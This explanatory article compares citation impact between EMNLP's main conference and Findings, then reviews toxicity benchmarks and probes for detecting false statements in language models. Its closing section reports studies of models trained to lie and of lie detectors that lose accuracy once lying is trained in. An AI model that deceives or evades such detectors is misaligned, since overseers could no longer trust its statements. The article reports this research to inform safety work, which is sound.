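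Average citations per paper do not depend on a volume's size as the h-index does, and KInIT found that Findings tended to be lower on that measure too. But a few very popular papers can distort an average. If one paper in a 500-paper volume averaging 20 citations gains another 5,000, the average rises to 30, while the h-index rises by at most one. Findings can include such papers, as the main conference can. The first EMNLP Findings volume, for example, includes RealToxicityPrompts, a very widely cited dataset. The gap is more convincing because it appears in both measures, which have different weaknesses.

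The comparison with A-ranked conferences is less reliable. KInIT included some conferences on recommender systems and hypertext mainly because its researchers used to publish there, and citation habits differ between fields. The boom in language models also increased citations to NLP papers from these years. CORE considers acceptance rates and the standing of a conference's organisers as well as citations, so a volume cited as often as A-ranked conferences would not necessarily get an A.

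The later volumes had also had little time to collect citations. By July 2024, EMNLP 2020 papers averaged 73 citations and EMNLP 2021 papers averaged 41, so a year can make a large difference. The smaller gap at EMNLP 2023 may therefore mean that Findings was catching up, or only that the 2023 papers had not been out long enough for a larger gap to develop.

### Better papers or a better label?

Main-conference papers may get more citations because they are better, because more people see them presented, or because readers trust the main-conference label. A comparison of averages mixes these together:

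average gap = what main-conference status adds to the papers that got it + the difference that would remain if all the papers had appeared in Findings

Suppose that main-conference papers average 40 citations and Findings papers average 28. We can't tell from these averages whether the gap of 12 comes entirely from the main conference's higher status, entirely from its papers being more citable to begin with, or partly from each.

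Even the second term measures more than quality. The founders of Findings wanted it to accept sound work on narrow subjects, and a paper that interests 50 people will get fewer citations than an equally good one that interests 5,000. Rogers and Augenstein similarly point out that citations in general depend on how niche the topic is, how much the authors promote the paper and how easily others can build on it.

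*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, August 2026) uses a newer dataset to study whether papers that report more powerful graphics processors (GPUs) get more citations. It covers 13,921 main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025, and repeats the analysis with 9,917 Findings papers. It does not report whether main-conference papers were cited more than Findings papers. Its combined model gives each year, conference and track (main or Findings) its own baseline, which absorbs any overall difference between the tracks.

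Their figures imply that better hardware among main-conference authors can explain very little of the citation gap, at least among papers that report their hardware. The median computing power reported was 455 trillion operations per second in main-conference papers and 360 trillion in Findings, a ratio of 1.27. Across both tracks, ten times the computing power was associated with a citation rank 3.9 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. A factor of 1.27 is about a tenth of the way to tenfold on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to roughly 0.4 of a percentile point.

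Another study from the same month looked at research practice instead of citations. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) compared the checklists completed for 1,809 main-conference and 1,405 Findings papers at EMNLP 2025. The checklist includes questions about whether a paper discusses its limitations and risks, documents its data, and describes its experiments fully.

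| | Main conference | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 57.8% | 55.5% |
| "No" answers | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| "Not applicable" answers | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| "No" answers with a very short or missing explanation | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Checklists that contradict themselves | 15.5% | 18.1% |

A checklist is contradictory if, for example, the authors answer that they used no human annotators and also that they reported how they paid them. Findings authors submitted contradictory checklists more often than main-conference authors. This is the clearest difference in the table, but it is only just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. Findings authors also did about seven percentage points worse at explaining why they had not discussed risks, though the main-conference figure comes from only 223 answers.

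The two groups therefore filled in the checklist with about equal care. This is weak evidence against the idea that Findings papers are much less thorough. Authors fill in the checklist themselves, and Jinnath and Zhao doubt that it measures quality at all. It also doesn't cover originality or importance, which are supposed to separate the main conference from Findings.

A more direct approach would be to compare papers that only just entered the main conference with papers that only just missed it. If reviewers' disagreement leaves many close cases to luck, the papers on either side of the line should be about equally good on average, and a citation gap between them would mostly reflect visibility and the label. KInIT and Chen and colleagues compare whole groups of papers, so their results cannot separate these effects from differences in quality.

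Such a study would need the review scores, which ACL Rolling Review does not make public. It would also have to account for the lack of a fixed score cutoff between the two groups. Senior area chairs reread borderline papers, as Anastasopoulos did at EMNLP 2023, and presumably pick the ones they think are better. The two groups could therefore differ in quality even among papers with identical scores.

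KInIT suggests checking how many authors publish in both the main conference and Findings, reasoning that a large overlap would point to similar quality. The overlap would show whether the papers come from the same research groups, but a group's best paper may go to the main conference and its second-best to Findings.

EACL's new rule allows a cruder test of the effect of visibility alone. If Findings papers lose citations because fewer people see them presented, the citation gap at EACL should narrow from 2026 onwards relative to the gap at conferences where presenting is optional. The result will probably take several years, because citations to the early EMNLP volumes built up slowly.

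## Language-model safety papers published in Findings of EMNLP

Influential work on language-model safety can appear in Findings of EMNLP, since citation averages are a poor guide to individual papers. The ACL Anthology lists three well-known examples: *RealToxicityPrompts* by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) and *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* by Azaria and Mitchell (2023). Other researchers have used, tested or disputed their results. Only a random sample of Findings papers could show how often such influential work appears there.

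### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web and some of it abusive. Gehman and colleagues studied how easily models reproduce abusive language, especially when the prompt is harmless.

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They scored the sentences with the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and it trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, and counted any text scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic.

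Toxic text is fairly rare online, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They cut every sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic by themselves and 77,000 were not. A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. If s₁ to s₂₅ are the scores for one prompt, the two measures are:

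- expected maximum toxicity = the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among s₁, …, s₂₅
- toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which that highest score is at least 0.5

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 attempts, so they can look alarming even for a model that is rarely toxic. Suppose that each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

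1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

A model that always wrote toxic continuations for 53% of prompts, and never for the rest, would have the same toxicity probability. But someone who saw a single continuation would face a 53% risk of reading toxic text with this model, compared with 3% with the other.

### What the first tests found

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, which takes a code specifying the kind of text to write. They ran CTRL with two codes, one for web pages and one for Wikipedia.

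| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

Harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation about half the time. GPT-3 scored almost the same as GPT-2, although it was more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested. For about 1,225 prompts, every model in the table produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others merely ended in an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

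The researchers then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Train further on documents with toxicity labels, then request non-toxic text | 84% | 44% |
| Block a list of swearwords and slurs | 81% | 43% |
| Make words associated with non-toxic text more likely | 80% | 39% |
| Train further on non-toxic documents only | 59% | 23% |
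| PPLM: adjust the model's internal values during writing, guided by a toxicity classifier | 49% | 17% |

Blocking bad words helped little, presumably because a sentence can insult people without using any of them. PPLM has the best figures, but its lead over further training may not be real unless Gehman and colleagues corrected for its smaller sample. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so they drew only 10 per prompt instead of 25. At a 3% risk per continuation, the chance of at least one toxic result is 26% in 10 attempts and 53% in 25.

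Further training on toxic documents had the opposite effect and raised the figure for non-toxic prompts to 77%. This is good evidence that training text affects toxicity, because the researchers changed the text and kept the model the same. They therefore examined GPT-2's original training data. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned.

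### Where Perspective and human readers disagree

The results depend on Perspective's toxicity scores, which Gehman and colleagues checked only on small samples. Their own judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. They warned that Perspective overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African-American English, and that using it to filter training data could remove writing by Black authors.

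A year later, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested these concerns by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and trying three ways to make it less toxic: filtering the training documents with Perspective, filtering the model's output with a separate classifier, and PPLM. The two filters together cut toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones.

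"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" reports human ratings of 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. The average human ratings broadly matched the Perspective scores, so the detoxification methods did reduce toxicity. Individual high scores were much less reliable. After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

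Part of the explanation may lie in how Jigsaw set the scale. Both Findings papers describe the scores as calibrated probabilities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute this, pointing out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data of which half was toxic. A score can be an accurate probability for that mixture and badly wrong for another. If s is the score and p is the share of toxic texts in the new collection, then

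odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p),

assuming that toxic texts, and likewise harmless ones, get the same spread of scores in both collections. When half the texts are toxic, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. When only 1% are toxic, the odds are 9 × 1/99, or about 8%. Successful detoxification lowers p, so false alarms make up a growing share of the high scores that remain.

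Bias accounts for some of the false alarms too. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters found no clear difference in toxicity between the model's continuations of tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English, but Perspective scored the first group as considerably more toxic. The raters judged only 100 texts per group, so they could have missed a modest difference.

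Strict filtering removed 78% of the training documents and left the model about as good at predicting text as one a third of its size. Prediction worsened more for African-American English than for white-aligned English, and more for text about actresses than for text about male actors. A team that looked only at toxicity scores would have missed these declines and might have kept filtering long after readers could notice any improvement.

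### Changes to Perspective

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. The number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

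These changes affected comparisons between models. HELM, a large public benchmark of language models, used 1,000 of the prompts and kept each model's scores from the time of its test. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37 on the share of toxic continuations. Rescoring unchanged text from a recent detoxification method lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Researchers who copy results from earlier papers and newly score only their own method can therefore report an improvement that was caused by Jigsaw's changes.

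The Anthology lists Pozzobon and colleagues' paper in the main conference of EMNLP 2023. Reviewers and chairs evidently thought the reliability of a Findings benchmark important enough to include there, though by then HELM and many other projects depended on the benchmark.

Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Companies also used it for both purposes. Jigsaw's head of engineering told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). If developers use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model, the evaluation will miss any error the two steps share. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier to avoid this, but still used Perspective to filter the training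 data.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. The prompts will remain usable, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new continuations or check old scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help with historical comparisons but not with testing new models.

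### RealToxicityPrompts in 2026

Researchers still use the dataset, usually a subset of about 1,200 difficult prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) calls it a "seminal benchmark" and uses the subset to test a detoxification method. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) does the same, following a 2025 protocol that replaces Perspective with Detoxify, an open classifier. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify, so its scores need not change over time. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and Hartmann and colleagues note that it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

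The models in these papers are often old. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* covers GPT-2, GPT-J and two versions of Mistral-7B, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, uses the smallest GPT-2. These results are better evidence about detoxification methods than about the assistants people use now.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared newer chat models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step, using Perspective to score their final answers to 1,200 toxic prompts. Average toxicity rose from 17.72% to 41.93% in models trained on written examples of reasoning, and to 31.37% in models trained by rewarding good answers. Instructions forbidding toxic content lowered the first group's score only to 40.89%. Given what Welbl and colleagues found, human ratings are needed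 to tell how much of the increase readers would notice, but a rise this large is unlikely to consist entirely of false alarms.

### Looking for lies inside a model

In their study of false statements, Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because truth affects what is likely to come next. For example, after a sentence claiming that the sun orbits the Earth, a text may well go on to call this an old misconception.

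Azaria and Mitchell's method feeds a sentence to the model and records the numbers, or activations, that one of its layers computes at the final word. A small neural network, called a probe, then uses these 4,096 numbers to estimate the probability that the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed only by learning facts about one subject.

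Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of five layers. OPT was only 54% accurate when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly. Its activations seem to have contained the information even though its answers did not reveal it.

The probe did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written, which is the harder and more useful case. Its best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the statements to choose a stricter cutoff for calling a statement true. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked whether the same statements were true. Although the paper's title mentions lying, the experiments tested only whether the probe could detect false statements. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false,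 and a model may just be mistaken.

### The reply

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, using code and data that Azaria and Mitchell shared. The new probes did well on the original kinds of sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true.

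| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The first set of probes labeled only 37% to 41% of the negated sentences correctly, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would give each negated sentence the same label as the original and get only about 18% right, so the result suggests that these probes partly ignored it. Probes whose training also included the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies did only a little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting a feature that accompanied truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

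Azaria and Mitchell's examples include two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", which the probe correctly rated as false. A probe that had only learned to associate "not" with falsehood would have rated them the same way, so the examples could not have exposed this problem.

In their reply, Levinstein and Herrmann used only layers near the end of the model, whereas Azaria and Mitchell got their best LLaMA results from the middle. A probe on a middle layer might have handled negation better. But this would not remove Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection, that a classifier trained on labelled sentences can learn any feature that happens to separate the true ones from the false ones. They did not conclude that language models lack beliefs, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

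A reply to Azaria and Mitchell's paper appeared on 30 June 2023, more than five months before Findings published the paper. The preprint had already attracted careful readers, so neither the Findings label nor a place at the conference can explain this early interest.

### Lie detectors now

Researchers have since moved from studying true and false sentences towards studying models that deliberately mislead. A fair test requires cases in which a model states the opposite of what it internally represents as true, and these are hard to produce. *Did you lie?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 13 reasoning models trained to lie. The researchers looked in each model's written reasoning for evidence that it held the opposite view to the one it stated. Most earlier models trained to lie did not meet this standard.

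Detectors worked better on more capable models when the researchers instructed the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or word probabilities became much less accurate when the researchers had trained the lying into a model. As with the failure on negated sentences, a probe that works in one setting may be useless in a slightly different one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which cites Levinstein and Herrmann, has "Role-Play Failures and Spurious Correlations" in its subtitle. According to *Did you lie?*, current detectors cannot support confident claims that a model is lying, though they may still be useful alongside other methods.
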